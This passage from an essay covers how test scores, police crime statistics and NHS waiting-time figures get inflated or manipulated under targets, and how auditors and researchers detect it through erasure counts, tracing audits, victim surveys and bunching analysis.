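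In Atlanta, the evidence came from erasures on the answer sheets. Scanners can detect where someone has erased a wrong answer and marked the right one, and in some Atlanta classes this had happened far more often than was normal across the state. State investigators interviewed staff, and many confessed. The investigators' 2011 report described cheating by teachers and principals in many schools, and a court later convicted several educators of racketeering. Counting erasures would not have exposed a teacher who read out the answers during the test, because the pupils would have had nothing to erase.

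Marking can also distort scores. On New York's Regents exams, which pupils must pass to finish high school, teachers used to mark their own school's papers and re-mark those just below the pass mark. Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), found that scores bunched just above the pass mark. They estimated the manipulation by comparing the actual distribution of scores with the smooth curve expected from honest marking. The bunching disappeared after New York stopped the re-marking and changed who marked the papers. Because the exams and pass marks stayed in place, this is strong evidence that the marking had caused the bunching.

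Some pupils who would have failed without the extra points went on to graduate, but others became less likely to take advanced courses, perhaps because a pass removed the reason to learn the basics properly. Bunching can show that people altered scores but not why, because the scores bunch in the same way whether a teacher adds two points out of kindness or to protect the school's record.

### Real gains under accountability

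If high stakes produced only gaming, pupils would do no better on anything outside the official test. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) tested this using NAEP scores. It compared states that had already judged schools by test results before the law, where the law changed less, with the other states. It found a significant gain in fourth-grade maths and some evidence of gains in eighth-grade maths among low achievers, but no gain in reading. Inflated scores on the states' own tests can't explain these gains, because the comparison didn't use those scores.

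David Deming and colleagues used measures even further removed from the test in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016). They followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into college and work, where schools could not have gamed the outcomes. Pupils at schools in danger of the lowest official rating did better on the state test, and later they were more likely to complete a four-year degree and earned more in their mid-twenties. Pupils at schools trying to reach a higher rating did not gain overall, and the low-scoring ones ended up with less education and lower earnings. These schools also classed more low scorers as special-education pupils, whose results didn't count.

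The Texas studies are therefore compatible, since TAAS scores can have risen much more than learning did while some schools under pressure still taught better. The simple model of a school that can both teach and game the test also predicts this when the two efforts don't compete strongly. In the schools chasing a higher rating, teaching and gaming seem more likely to have competed strongly.

### Stakes or lax security

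Richard Phelps, a critic of Koretz's work, agrees that score inflation is real and common, but argues in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010) that lax test security causes it, whatever the stakes. The title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average. Phelps revisits the reports of John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor who found in 1987 that every state was scoring above the national average on commercial elementary-school tests. Districts gave these tests themselves, and staff could look at the questions beforehand, reuse the same form every year and allow pupils as much time as they liked.

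Only one of the tests Cannell examined carried direct consequences set by the state, and Phelps found no sign that stakes explained which states had inflated scores. States whose pupils generally did poorly had the most inflation, whether or not they ran a high-stakes test. Phelps also objects that Koretz and his colleagues count a test as high-stakes merely because newspapers print the results, a definition that would cover almost any public test. He therefore does not consider the 1991 district a high-stakes case.

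The objection about definitions has force, but it doesn't show that score inflation is unrelated to stakes. By Phelps's own account, administrators used the rising scores to advertise their performance, so they had something to gain even though no law rewarded them. Cannell's data suggest that a modest motive is enough to inflate scores when test security is poor, so a test may not be safe just because it has no formal consequences.

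Poor security can't easily explain the 1991 results, however. If teachers had leaked questions or corrected answers, their pupils should have done much worse on the parallel form, which had new questions. They did about as well on it, but their skill didn't carry over to Test C. We would expect this pattern from teaching to a predictable type of test. Only about 135 pupils took the parallel form, and having already sat Test B may have helped them a little, so some cheating could have gone unnoticed.

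Nonpartisan Education Review's *Dismissive Reviews in Education Policy Research*, a list of Phelps's criticisms, adds that experiments on test coaching have found only modest effects. Those results may not apply well to schools that reorganise their teaching around a test for years. In Texas, teachers gave TAAS to their own pupils, so preparation and loose security may both have contributed to the score gains. Comparing TAAS with NAEP can't separate the two effects.

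A designer can act without settling the argument. Phelps favours having outsiders give the test, which would make cheating harder but would leave a predictable test open to coaching. Klein and colleagues propose judging schools by having outsiders test a sample of pupils, and keeping a separate test for decisions about individual pupils. They also recommend a regular audit with a different test. Cech reports that states and districts had repeatedly refused when Koretz and other researchers asked to check for score inflation, and that Koretz wanted federal law to require independent evaluations.

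## Police statistics: tracing reports from the first call to the final record

A researcher who doubts a police force's crime figures can take individual reports from the public and find out what became of each one, whereas one who doubts a school's test scores has to give the pupils another test. Tracing reports was hard in the police departments Campbell described, because no independent record of complaints existed. Today most people report crimes by telephone, and police control rooms log the calls.

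### Where a crime can disappear

In England and Wales, a call handler usually logs a call as an incident and gives it an opening code, such as burglary. An officer may then visit, and the police decide whether to create a crime record. Only crime records count towards the official figures.

A crime can drop out of the statistics if the police close the incident without recording a crime. The police can also record it as a less serious offence. In one case, attackers punched and kicked a young woman and took her trainers and house keys. An officer recorded a robbery, but the investigator later decided that the shoes had probably fallen off and changed it to an assault. The police can also record a crime correctly and cancel it later, which British officers called "no-criming".

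National rules limit all of these decisions. The police must record a crime if the events as reported probably amount to one and there is no credible evidence to the contrary. To cancel a record, they need new, verifiable information that no crime took place, for example when the owner of a car reported stolen finds it where he parked it. Failing to prove the crime is not enough. In one case, a 13-year-old reported a rape, and officers cancelled the record after a full investigation found no witnesses and no proof. Under the rules, the record should have stayed.

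### Starting from the call

These cases come from *Crime-recording* (2014), a report by HMIC, the official police inspectorate, on all 43 forces in England and Wales. The inspectors examined 10,267 reports of crime, most of them from incident logs. They listened to recorded calls, decided what the police should have recorded, and looked for a matching crime record.

They made several choices that protected the result:

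- They picked incidents by opening code. If a call handler had logged a burglary and an officer had closed it as a "suspicious incident", a sample based on the closing code would have missed it.
- They used reports from the year to October 2013, before they announced the inspection, so that forces couldn't improve their recording for the occasion.
- They took extra cases of rarer crimes such as robbery and sexual offences, then weighted the results so that these didn't count too heavily in the national figure.
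- An expert from outside the audit team reviewed the decisions, and forces could challenge them.

The inspectors concluded that the police had recorded 81 per cent of the crimes reported to them, give or take 2 points. They put the number missing at more than 800,000 a year. Because the missing crimes are a share of all those reported, the published count would have to rise by more than 19 per cent to include them:

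| Type of crime | Reported crimes left unrecorded | Rise in the count if police had recorded them all |
|---|---|---|
| All crime except fraud | 19% | 23% |
| Violence | 33% | 49% |
| Sexual offences | 26% | 35% |
| Criminal damage | 14% | 16% |
| Burglary | 11% | 12% |

Once the police had recorded a crime, they usually put it in the right category. The inspectors judged 96 per cent of classifications correct, so downgrading was a much smaller problem than failing to record crimes.

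Decisions to cancel a recorded crime were less reliable. Of the 3,246 that the inspectors reviewed, 664 were wrong, including 220 of the 1,077 cancelled rape reports. The police cancelled only about 3 per cent of all recorded crimes, so if a fifth of those decisions were wrong, as in the violence, robbery and rape cases that the inspectors checked, the errors removed about 0.6 per cent of recorded crime. This hardly affects the national total, but a wrong cancellation can end the investigation of a serious crime. In over 800 of the cases reviewed, there was also no evidence that the police had told the victim about the cancellation.

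A low cancellation rate isn't always a good sign, because a force that records very few crimes has few to cancel. When South Wales Police started recording crimes during or soon after the first call, staff at first recorded too many. The cancellation rate reached almost 10 per cent for crimes they classified between 15 and 30 minutes after the report.

### What the audit could not see

The sample came from control rooms and from centres that record crimes directly over the telephone, which together accounted for 92 per cent of recorded crime. The inspectors also checked some separate computer systems that specialist units used for cases such as child abuse. They found 912 crimes there, of which the police had recorded only 500 (55 per cent). If the recording rate were as low for every route outside the main sample, the national rate would be about 78 per cent instead of 81. This figure is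 rough because the inspectors didn't design that part of the check to be statistically reliable.

The 98 per cent recording rate for the recording centres is probably too high. Police had recorded 783 of the 799 crimes that inspectors identified there, but the sample came from a system that mainly held crimes already recorded, so it could not include a call that staff had failed to enter. A tracing audit therefore needs to draw its sample from a point before anyone decides whether to record a crime.

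Some reports leave no record, so an audit of files cannot find them. An inspector happened to be at a police station's front counter when a woman reported the theft of her phone, her handbag and £40. The clerk ignored the bag and the money and told her that he would not record a crime unless she could give the phone's serial number, which the rules don't require.

The audit was also too small to rank individual forces. Hampshire police had recorded 67 of the 112 crimes found in their incident logs, and West Midlands police had recorded 328 of 332. Hampshire's rate of 60 per cent has a margin of sampling error of about 9 points either way. The difference between these two forces is far too large for chance to explain, but most forces were closer together. HMIC said that samples big enough to judge each force would have been unaffordable.

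### Asking the victims

A survey of the public can reveal crimes that the police never recorded. The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks people in about 35,000 households a year what crimes they have suffered and whether they told the police. For types of crime that both sources cover, statisticians compare the number of crimes victims say they reported with the number the police recorded.

The police can't easily influence the survey, because the interviewers don't work for them and the people interviewed gain nothing from a higher or lower figure. An officer who talks a victim out of making a report can keep the crime out of the police figures, but the victim can still describe it to an interviewer.

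Until the late 1990s, police records contained only 50 to 60 per cent of the crimes that victims said they had reported. The share rose to around 90 per cent after a new recording standard was introduced in 2002, and was still at that level in about 2007. It fell to 71 per cent by 2011–12 and recovered to 81 per cent in 2013–14.

Outside auditors examined police recording four times between 2003 and 2007, and then stopped. HMIC thinks that ending these audits probably contributed to the decline, as performance targets took hold. The timing of the decline fits the end of the audits better than it fits the national targets. Ministers introduced those targets at about the same time as the recording standard, when recording was improving, and abolished them in 2010, when it was still getting worse. But local managers often set their own targets, and a single national data series can't separate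 the effects of audits, rules and targets.

The survey comparison and the inspectors' audit both gave 81 per cent, but they agree less closely than this suggests. The police figures in the survey comparison include crimes against businesses and under-16s, which the survey leaves out, and this raises the ratio. People also forget crimes or misremember when they happened. These problems don't change much from year to year, so the trend is more reliable than the level. The survey can't cover murder, because it relies on interviewing victims, and it is too small to judge single forces.

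The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, withdrew the "National Statistics" label from police-recorded crime in January 2014, before the inspectors had reported their results. Evidence was accumulating that the underlying data might not be reliable. Recording has improved since then. A 2024 review by the Office for Statistics Regulation, the Authority's regulatory arm, cited an inspectorate estimate that forces were recording about 92 per cent of crimes other than fraud. The regulator had restored the label to the homicide figures in 2016, but still not to the police figures as a whole.

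### Pressure or poor supervision

The audit showed that the police had failed to record about a fifth of reported crimes, but it couldn't show why. For the reports logged as incidents, the inspectors studied all 1,159 failures to record. They attributed about half to inadequate supervision, 21 per cent to staff not knowing the rules, and just over a quarter to the police or the victim losing touch or giving up. This last group included cases where officers wrongly disbelieved the victim. In 19 per cent of cases, which the inspectors counted under poor supervision, the file contained no reason, so they couldn't tell from it whether the officer had been busy, careless or following an order.

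The inspectors also looked for deliberate distortion by writing to 20 people whose evidence to a parliamentary committee had suggested they knew of it directly. One gave an interview and one replied by letter, and neither backed up the claim. A former Metropolitan Police officer who had made elaborate allegations could not support them either.

An anonymous online survey gave a different impression. More than 17,000 officers and staff replied, and over 8,600 of them said they made recording decisions. About a fifth of those involved in recording said that, in the previous six months, somebody had pressed them not to record a crime. They most often blamed the pressure on their immediate supervisors or senior managers' concern about performance.

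We can't take that fifth as an estimate for the whole police service, because people with a grievance were more likely to respond and the response rate ranged from 0.3 per cent of staff in one force to 36 per cent in another. The lack of firm proof doesn't show that pressure was rare, since a sergeant can apply it in conversation and a junior officer risks a great deal by reporting it. HMIC was also in an awkward position, because by its own account it had once strongly promoted police targets.

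The inspectors did find one written instruction, an email in which an assistant chief constable, worried that burglary and robbery figures were too high, told all staff to investigate such reports before recording them. Some officers took this to mean they needed to record only what they thought strictly necessary. In another force, middle managers competed with each other over crime figures, and officers felt under "subtle pressure" to stay within their targets.

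The mistakes also seem one-sided. In earlier checks of almost 3,000 incidents from eight forces, inspectors hadn't found a single crime recorded that shouldn't have been. If officers were merely confused, they should have made some errors of that kind. But tired officers with no interest in the figures would make the same mistakes, because recording a crime creates work.

Nationally, the police recorded burglaries better than any other type of crime the audit measured separately, and robberies better than violence or sexual offences. Forces often set targets for burglary and robbery, the crimes the email concerned, so we would expect these to be recorded worst if targets were the main cause of under-recording. However, burglary victims often need the crime recorded to make an insurance claim, which may have limited the effect of targets on the burglary figures.

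### New York's CompStat

In the early 1990s the New York City Police Department developed CompStat, a system in which senior officers use current crime figures to decide where to send police and to hold local commanders to account. Many other forces copied it. The system gave commanders a strong personal stake in crime counts that their own staff produced.

John Eterno, a former New York police captain, and Eli Silverman, a criminologist, surveyed retired officers from the city's force who had held the rank of captain or above. More than a hundred said that pressure to reduce crime had led police to manipulate reports. Their accounts are more credible than rumour because the officers were senior and no longer had a job to lose. The survey can't show how many reports were changed, since several officers may have known of the same cases.

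Outside lawyers appointed by the police commissioner to review the department's checks reported in 2013 that misclassified reports had an appreciable effect on some of the published crime rates. They also thought the department's audits were much better at spotting a report in the wrong category than a complaint that an officer had never written down. An auditor who starts with the written reports has no record of the missing ones to check.

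### Washington, 2025–26

Washington's police adopted parts of the CompStat approach in 2002. In August 2025 President Trump declared a crime emergency in the city, sent in federal forces and accused the city of publishing false crime figures. That December, the Republican-led House Oversight Committee alleged in a report that the police chief, Pamela Smith, had pressed officers to manipulate the data to make the city look safer (Lybrand, *13 DC police officers placed on leave following probe*). Smith, who resigned that month, denied the allegation.

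The committee's Democrats called the investigation "an assault on reality". They wrote that police commanders had "uniformly testified" that crime had fallen significantly since 2023. That testimony counters Trump's claim that crime was out of control, but it doesn't settle whether officers downgraded reports, because crime could have fallen while the official figures exaggerated the fall.

Other inquiries found more direct signs of distortion. The Associated Press reported that the US Attorney's office had found a significant number of reports misclassified in ways that made crime look lower. Neither that office nor the House committee found grounds for criminal charges. According to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*, an internal police investigation concluded that Smith's treatment of her commanders had a "drastic and negative effect", but did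 not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime.

In May 2026 the interim chief, Jeffery Carroll, announced that 13 officers were on administrative leave and might lose their jobs. He gave no details of the investigators' findings, and some of the 13 had already been on leave for other reasons. By late July two had left the department. The suspensions suggest that the department believed it had evidence of individual misconduct, but outsiders cannot judge the strength of that evidence without the details.

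The mayor had meanwhile asked the D.C. Office of the Inspector General, the city's watchdog, to examine the allegations. To avoid repeating the other inquiries, the inspectors checked whether the police department's safeguards worked. *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) concluded that the safeguards had broken down over a decade.

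Until about 2013, a separate unit checked that the category of each crime matched the officer's written account. Its staff worked outside the patrol command and could send reports back for correction. The department disbanded the unit and never replaced it. Authorised users of the records system could change an approved report, including the type of crime, without a second approval and without telling the officer who wrote it. The system logged these edits, but nobody was assigned to review the log.

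The D.C. Office of the Inspector General did not find that anyone had deliberately falsified figures, but this doesn't clear the department, because the inspectors said they had not set out to determine whether particular reports were accurate. They heard from staff that supervisors had influenced classifications to match the crime trends they expected or wanted. These accounts came from 30 voluntary interviews, which can't show how often this happened.

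A tracing audit like the English one could have gone further by using the edit log, which should let auditors find the reports changed after approval, compare each with the original account, and see whether the changes mostly made the recorded crime less serious. This would not prove why anyone made the changes, but it would show which users made them and when, so investigators would know whom to question.

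The department agreed to all five of the inspectors' recommendations and is setting up a new branch to check reports. But it refused to compare those reports with emergency calls. It argued that operators aren't trained in the criminal code and sort calls into broad categories, so an officer at the scene will often reach a different conclusion. The inspectors replied that they didn't regard such differences as errors. They wanted an occasional comparison to find calls that had produced no report, or too few.

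In August 2025 a police supervisor told a dispatcher to log three calls under one case number, believing that they concerned a single event. They were three burglaries close together, and the police recorded them correctly only because the dispatcher questioned the instruction. It may have been an honest mistake, but a branch that checks only finished reports would not have caught it.

The department is right that a call and a report can legitimately differ. The English inspectors dealt with this by listening to the calls and judging each case under the recording rules. If Washington's police resemble the English forces, missing reports would be a bigger problem than the misclassified ones the new branch is looking for.

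### Why homicides are harder to hide

Homicide is the hardest crime figure for police to manipulate. A killing usually leaves a body, and a doctor or medical examiner who doesn't answer to the police has to certify the cause of death. Relatives and reporters also notice. A commander can reclassify a robbery as a theft by changing a line on a form, but hiding a murder would require help from people who gain nothing by it.

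Two official counts can differ. For 2025 the Washington police published 126 homicides, while the federal crime database showed 116. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General considers each figure correct under its own rules. The police use the city's legal definitions and the date of the report, while the federal system uses its own definitions and the date of the crime. The federal system also counts every victim and includes other police agencies, which should make its figure higher. If the rules explain the whole gap, the differences in definitions and dates must lower the federal figure by more than these additions raise it. Anyone comparing the two counts needs to know the rules before suspecting fraud.

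Police in Washington counted 274 homicides in 2023, 187 in 2024 and 126 in 2025, which supports the claim that serious violence there had declined. With counts this size, chance alone could move the total by roughly 20 or 30 from one year to the next, but not by nearly 150 over two years.

Homicides are too rare and too different from other crimes for their count to confirm the other crime figures. Assaults are much easier to downgrade than homicides, and even honest counts of them depend on definitions. An attack with pepper spray can be a simple assault under Washington, D.C., law and an aggravated assault under the federal rules. A victim survey would be the natural way to check the police figures, but the US national survey interviews too few people in the city to give reliable yearly estimates.

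## Hospital waiting targets: looking at what happens just before the deadline

Police can lower a crime figure by leaving out reports. A hospital with a waiting-time target can also record a patient who would have missed the deadline as meeting it, either by treating the patient sooner or by altering the record. Both make recorded waits bunch just before the deadline, a pattern researchers have studied most closely in England.

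From 2001 the government gave each hospital and ambulance organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS) a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The NHS calls these organisations trusts. The rating drew on about 50 indicators, but a few key targets mattered most. A trust that missed them could end up with no stars and its chief executive could be out of a job, while a trust that did well gained more freedom from central control. Gwyn Bevan, a management professor who had helped to develop the ratings, and the political scientist Christopher Hood called this regime "targets and terror". Three of the key targets produced most of the evidence:

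- Emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours of arrival. The required share was 90 per cent in March 2003 and 98 per cent by January 2005, and the government lowered it to 95 per cent in 2010.
- Ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies, known as category A calls, within eight minutes.
- Hospitals had to keep the longest wait for a non-emergency admission under 18 months by March 2001, and the limit then fell in steps to six months by the end of 2005.

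The reported figures improved quickly. In 2002, 23 per cent of emergency patients stayed longer than four hours. By spring 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were coming. The number of people who had waited over nine months for admission fell from 185,000 in March 1998 to 41 in March 2005.

The ambulance figures suggest that the consequences attached to the target mattered more than the target itself. England set the eight-minute target in 1996, but in the year to March 2000 only one of 17 trusts with comparable data met it. The target began to count towards the star ratings at the end of 2002, and in the year to March 2005, 14 of the 17 exceeded it. Bevan and Hood (2006) point out in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* that the Welsh ambulance service had the same target without the ratings, and its figure stayed at about 50 per cent.

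### Counting the excess

Economists developed a method for measuring bunching to study taxpayers who report incomes just below a threshold. It estimates how many cases would have fallen in each interval without the threshold, then calculates how many extra cases fell on the safe side.

Suppose that an emergency department records how many patients leave in each ten-minute interval after arrival. Away from the four-hour mark the numbers fall steadily, by 4 from each interval to the next. They are 92 and 88 in the two intervals up to 210 minutes, and 48 and 44 in the two after 300 minutes. An analyst sets aside everything from 211 to 300 minutes, where the deadline may have changed behaviour, and continues the line through the gap. With these invented figures, the result is:

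| Minutes after arrival | Patients who left | Estimate without the target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211–220 | 94 | 84 | +10 |
| 221–230 | 120 | 80 | +40 |
| 231–240 | 226 | 76 | +150 |
| 241–250 | 12 | 72 | −60 |
| 251–260 | 18 | 68 | −50 |
| 261–270 | 24 | 64 | −40 |
| 271–280 | 32 | 60 | −28 |
| 281–290 | 40 | 56 | −16 |
| 291–300 | 46 | 52 | −6 |

In the half-hour before the deadline, 440 patients left instead of the expected 240, an excess of 200. In the hour after it, 200 fewer left than expected. These two numbers must match if the target changed only when patients left and not how many came, so analysts widen the period they examine around the deadline until they do. Using the middle of each time interval, the 200 extra patients left after 232 minutes on average, and the 200 missing ones would have left after about 260. The target therefore made these patients leave about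 28 minutes earlier on average. Across all 612 patients who left in the period around the deadline, the average reduction is about 9 minutes.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, applied this method to 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They fitted a curve instead of a straight line and left the range from 180 to 400 minutes out of the fit. They had little choice of method, because nobody had collected systematic data on these waits before the target and no English hospital was exempt from it to serve as a comparison. They found a very large spike at four hours, while data from a large American hospital without such a target had no spike. They estimated that the target shortened stays by an average of 21 minutes for patients in the 180 to 400 minute range, and by 59 minutes for those it moved across the deadline.

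The size of a spike depends on the curve, so the researchers tried different curves and starting points and got similar results. But no curve can show whether doctors treated a patient faster, staff put the patient on a ward to stop the clock, or somebody changed the recorded departure time.

### Altered times

Gruber and his colleagues looked for invented times by checking the last digit of each recorded wait. Real waits should end in each digit equally often, whereas people who make up numbers tend to favour some digits. They concluded that staff had probably miscoded less than 1 per cent of records. They also noted that 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, although a hospital that missed it in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient. Those hospitals would have had good reason to alter a few more records if doing so had been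 easy. The digit test would not catch a nurse who recorded a discharge at 3 hours 52 minutes while the patient was still in a cubicle, because that time would come from a real clock.

The evidence of falsification is stronger in the ambulance service. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement found "corrected" response times in a third of ambulance trusts. In unaltered records, the number of responses declines unevenly from one minute to the next. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes and a shortage just afterwards, which strongly suggests that somebody had rewritten times of between eight and nine minutes. An emergency department can watch the clock and discharge a patient at the last moment, but a crew driving to a cardiac arrest has no reason to take just under eight minutes if it could arrive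 in six.

Ambulance trusts could also meet the target without altering the recorded times. Individual trusts classed from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent of calls as life-threatening, and the rules did not make clear when the clock started. Critics alleged that some trusts had moved depots from the countryside into towns, where more calls were within easy reach.

*Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments* (Locker and Mason, 2005) found that departures peaked at the four-hour mark, though much less sharply than ambulance arrivals did at eight minutes. Besides the patients kept waiting in ambulances outside, inspectors found that staff had put trolleys in hallways and counted them as "beds", which met a separate rule that patients must reach a bed within 12 hours.

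Some departments improved only while they were being monitored. The government monitored waits nationally for one week in March 2003, and Munro, Mason and Nicholl surveyed departments about the measures they had taken in response (*Effectiveness of measures to reduce emergency department waiting times*, 2006). The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, reported that many hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for that week.

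Patient surveys provide a second measure. In 2002–03, 69 per cent of patients said they had left within four hours, and in 2004–05, 77 per cent did. The official figure rose from 77 per cent in 2002 to 96 per cent in 2004–05. The surveys therefore show a gain of 8 points, less than half the official gain of about 19. The comparison is rough, because the periods don't match exactly and few people time their visit to the minute. But memory errors should have been similar in both surveys, so they can't easily explain why the gap grew.

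### Taking people off the list

Managers can meet a target for the longest wait on a list in a different way, by no longer counting the people who have waited longest. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that nine NHS trusts had "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The worst cases looked like deliberate manipulation, while in others junior staff had followed an established but incorrect procedure. Five of the nine cases were discovered only after pressure from outsiders. Three had gone on for about three years or longer, so they must have begun before the star ratings, when long waits were already a political embarrassment.

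In 2002 another auditor, the Audit Commission, made spot checks at 41 trusts. It found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, and evidence that three had deliberately misreported waiting lists. After checking 55 trusts, it concluded that the errors were not large enough to undermine the national trends.

Scotland had no star ratings and much weaker pressure, yet its published lists also left out patients, those whom hospitals had coded as unavailable, as low clinical priority or as waiting for highly specialised treatment. In December 2002 nearly 109,000 people were waiting, but the published total was under 79,000. Propper, Sutton and colleagues obtained the unpublished records for *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2007). In the published figures, the share of patients waiting over a year was at or near zero throughout. If the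 missing patients had been counted, Scotland would have failed its own 12-month guarantee.

The best-known American case came to light in 2014 at Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The department wanted new patients to get an appointment within 14 days, and managers' performance reviews took this into account. Its inspector general found about 1,700 veterans in Phoenix, Arizona, who were waiting for a primary care appointment but were not on the official list. In a sample of 226 veterans, the average wait was 115 days, but the hospital had reported 24. Some schedulers had found the first free slot and entered its date as the one the veteran had asked for, so the recorded wait was zero. The secretary of veterans affairs, Eric Shinseki, resigned. Whistleblowers had linked the delays to deaths. The inspectors found harmful delays but could not establish that delay had caused any particular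 death.

The Phoenix inspectors started with individual patients rather than the official list and worked out how long each had waited, much as the English police inspectors started with calls.

In England the removal of patients became an issue again in 2025. By June 2024 the NHS was missing nine of the eleven waiting targets in its constitution's handbook, according to the Nuffield Trust (2024), a health research charity. It had last met the four-hour target in 2015, according to National Health Executive's *New research lays waiting time target failures bare*. The Labour government elected that summer promised that by 2029 patients would again start non-emergency treatment within 18 weeks of referral, with 8 per cent allowed to wait longer. The commentary site Health Policy Insight discussed the pledge as part of a possible return of targets and terror.

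Hospitals can shorten a waiting list through "validation", in which staff check the records and remove people who have already had treatment, have died or no longer want it. NHS England paid hospitals to do more of this in 2025. Cleaning a list is legitimate and necessary, since in the early 2000s about 15 per cent of the people who left English lists each quarter were removed without being admitted. Critics objected that paying for removals rewards hospitals for a shorter list whether or not anybody has seen a doctor.

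Outsiders can estimate the number of removals by subtraction, because the NHS publishes the size of the list, the number of people joining it and the number starting treatment. If a list begins the month with 100,000 entries, and 20,000 people join while 17,000 start treatment, it should end at 103,000. If the hospital reports 99,000, then 4,000 entries were removed without treatment. The total doesn't show how many of these were duplicates and how many were patients who missed one letter and still need a new hip. To find out, somebody independent would have to contact a random sample of the 4,000. A rise in removals soon after a payment begins would be a good reason to do this.

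### Four meanings of a met target

Bevan and Hood argue that when a trust reports that it has met a target, neither the government nor the public can tell which of four things has happened:

- The trust is performing well, in the work that the target covers and in everything else.
- It is doing the targeted work well and neglecting something that nobody measures.
- It has hit the number while defeating the purpose of the target.
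- It has missed the target and hidden this, by exploiting vague definitions or inventing data.

The worst documented harm came from neglecting care that had no target. A hospital eye service in Bristol met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. A parliamentary committee heard that at least 25 patients had lost their sight over two years as a result.

Some family doctors' practices responded to a target in a way that defeated its purpose. Patients were supposed to get an appointment within two working days, so these practices refused to book any further ahead than that. In one survey, 30 per cent of patients said they couldn't book three or more working days in advance. A patient who wanted to see the doctor the following Thursday had to ring again on Tuesday and might not get an appointment, but the practice still recorded the target as met.

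The star ratings could also miss very serious failures. A study of adult critical care found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of that care. Bevan and Hood add that high death rates among children having heart surgery at Bristol in the 1990s would not have lowered the trust's rating if star ratings had existed then. The murders committed by Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients, also would not have affected his local trust's stars, because the ratings did not count deaths of either kind.

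Bevan and Hood could not say how common each of the four outcomes was, because nobody audited the data systematically. Evidence of gaming emerged by chance, from particular inquiries and anecdotes, and in the studies they found, it involved between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations. They suspected that the government preferred not to look, since it wanted good figures as much as the trusts did. They also feared that the regime would corrupt honest managers, because a manager who truthfully reports a bad month loses stars to a neighbour who doesn't, and may start misreporting too.

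### England against Scotland

If gaming had produced the whole improvement, patients in England would have waited as long as before. Carol Propper and her colleagues tested this by comparing England with Scotland, which had similar health service policies until 1999 and then chose not to adopt the English regime. They subtracted the change in Scottish waits from the change in English waits to remove the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally.

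The result held in both the official lists and the hospital records of admitted patients. The share of people waiting over six months fell by about 20 per cent relative to Scotland, the share over nine months by about 35 per cent, and the share over a year by about 60 per cent. England had also increased health spending and staff numbers. Adjusting for these made the estimated effect smaller but did not remove it.

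A later paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), looked at the whole range of waits and at what else had changed. It put the average reduction at 13 days, and the reduction in the wait that only the slowest tenth of admissions exceeded at 55 days. Much of this comes from Scotland, where the average wait rose by about 12 days after the researchers allowed for a trend common to both countries. In England it fell by less than a day. The 13 days are therefore a real gain only if English waits would otherwise have lengthened as Scottish ones did. This is plausible, because waits in Wales and Northern Ireland moved in a similar direction to Scotland's.

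Propper and her colleagues did not find the side effects critics had expected. Non-emergency admissions rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland, while emergency admissions and lengths of stay were unaffected. They found no sign that hospitals had put routine patients ahead of urgent ones, and no fall in quality of care on the outcomes they could measure, mostly deaths. Some hospitals took patients off lists, temporarily or permanently, but the researchers concluded that this had not harmed patients' health. However, death rates would miss the suffering of someone who waits an extra year for a cataract operation.

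Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, also looked for side effects of the four-hour rule. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts in England, they found dramatic improvements in waits between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of the predicted harms. Their search could find only predicted harms that showed up in hospital data, and it would not rule out damage at individual hospitals, like the loss of sight in Bristol.

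### The four-hour rule and deaths

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye also asked whether patients who left the emergency department sooner because of the rule did better or worse afterwards. Simply comparing patients who left just before four hours with those who left earlier would be misleading, because the group just before the deadline includes people who would otherwise have stayed longer, and such patients tend to be sicker.

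They used the bunching estimate to correct for this. In the invented department, 440 patients left in the half-hour before the deadline. Without the target, 240 of them would still have left then and 200 would have left later. Suppose that without the target, doctors would have admitted 30 per cent of the 240 to a ward and 45 per cent of the 200. That makes 72 plus 90, or 162 admissions. If the records show 185, the target caused 23 extra admissions. The same calculation works for deaths.

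In the real data, the chance of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, about 12 per cent above the expected level. The extra patients received no measurable additional treatment on the wards. Hospitals appear to have admitted them mainly to meet the deadline, which is a form of gaming. The government's average payment for a patient's inpatient care rose by $126, or 5 per cent.

Deaths within 30 days nevertheless fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent. After a year the reduction was about 3 per cent. The hospitals could not have produced this fall by altering their own records, because the death data come from the Office for National Statistics. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), the final version of the study, reports the same figures of 21 minutes and 14 per cent.

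The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the rule didn't affect patients who left within three hours. If staff neglected them to treat those close to the deadline, the gain for some patients would hide a loss for others. The researchers checked whether new arrivals waited longer when many patients were nearing four hours. They found this effect among arrivals likely to stay more than three hours, but not among those likely to leave sooner.

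The other assumption is that the patients the rule moved forward were typical of those who would have stayed late. If doctors had hurried the healthier ones, fewer of them would have died even if speed had no benefit. Patients' ages and the share arriving by ambulance showed no sign of this. Earlier medical records suggested that the patients moved forward were slightly sicker than the rest, which would make the estimated benefit too small.

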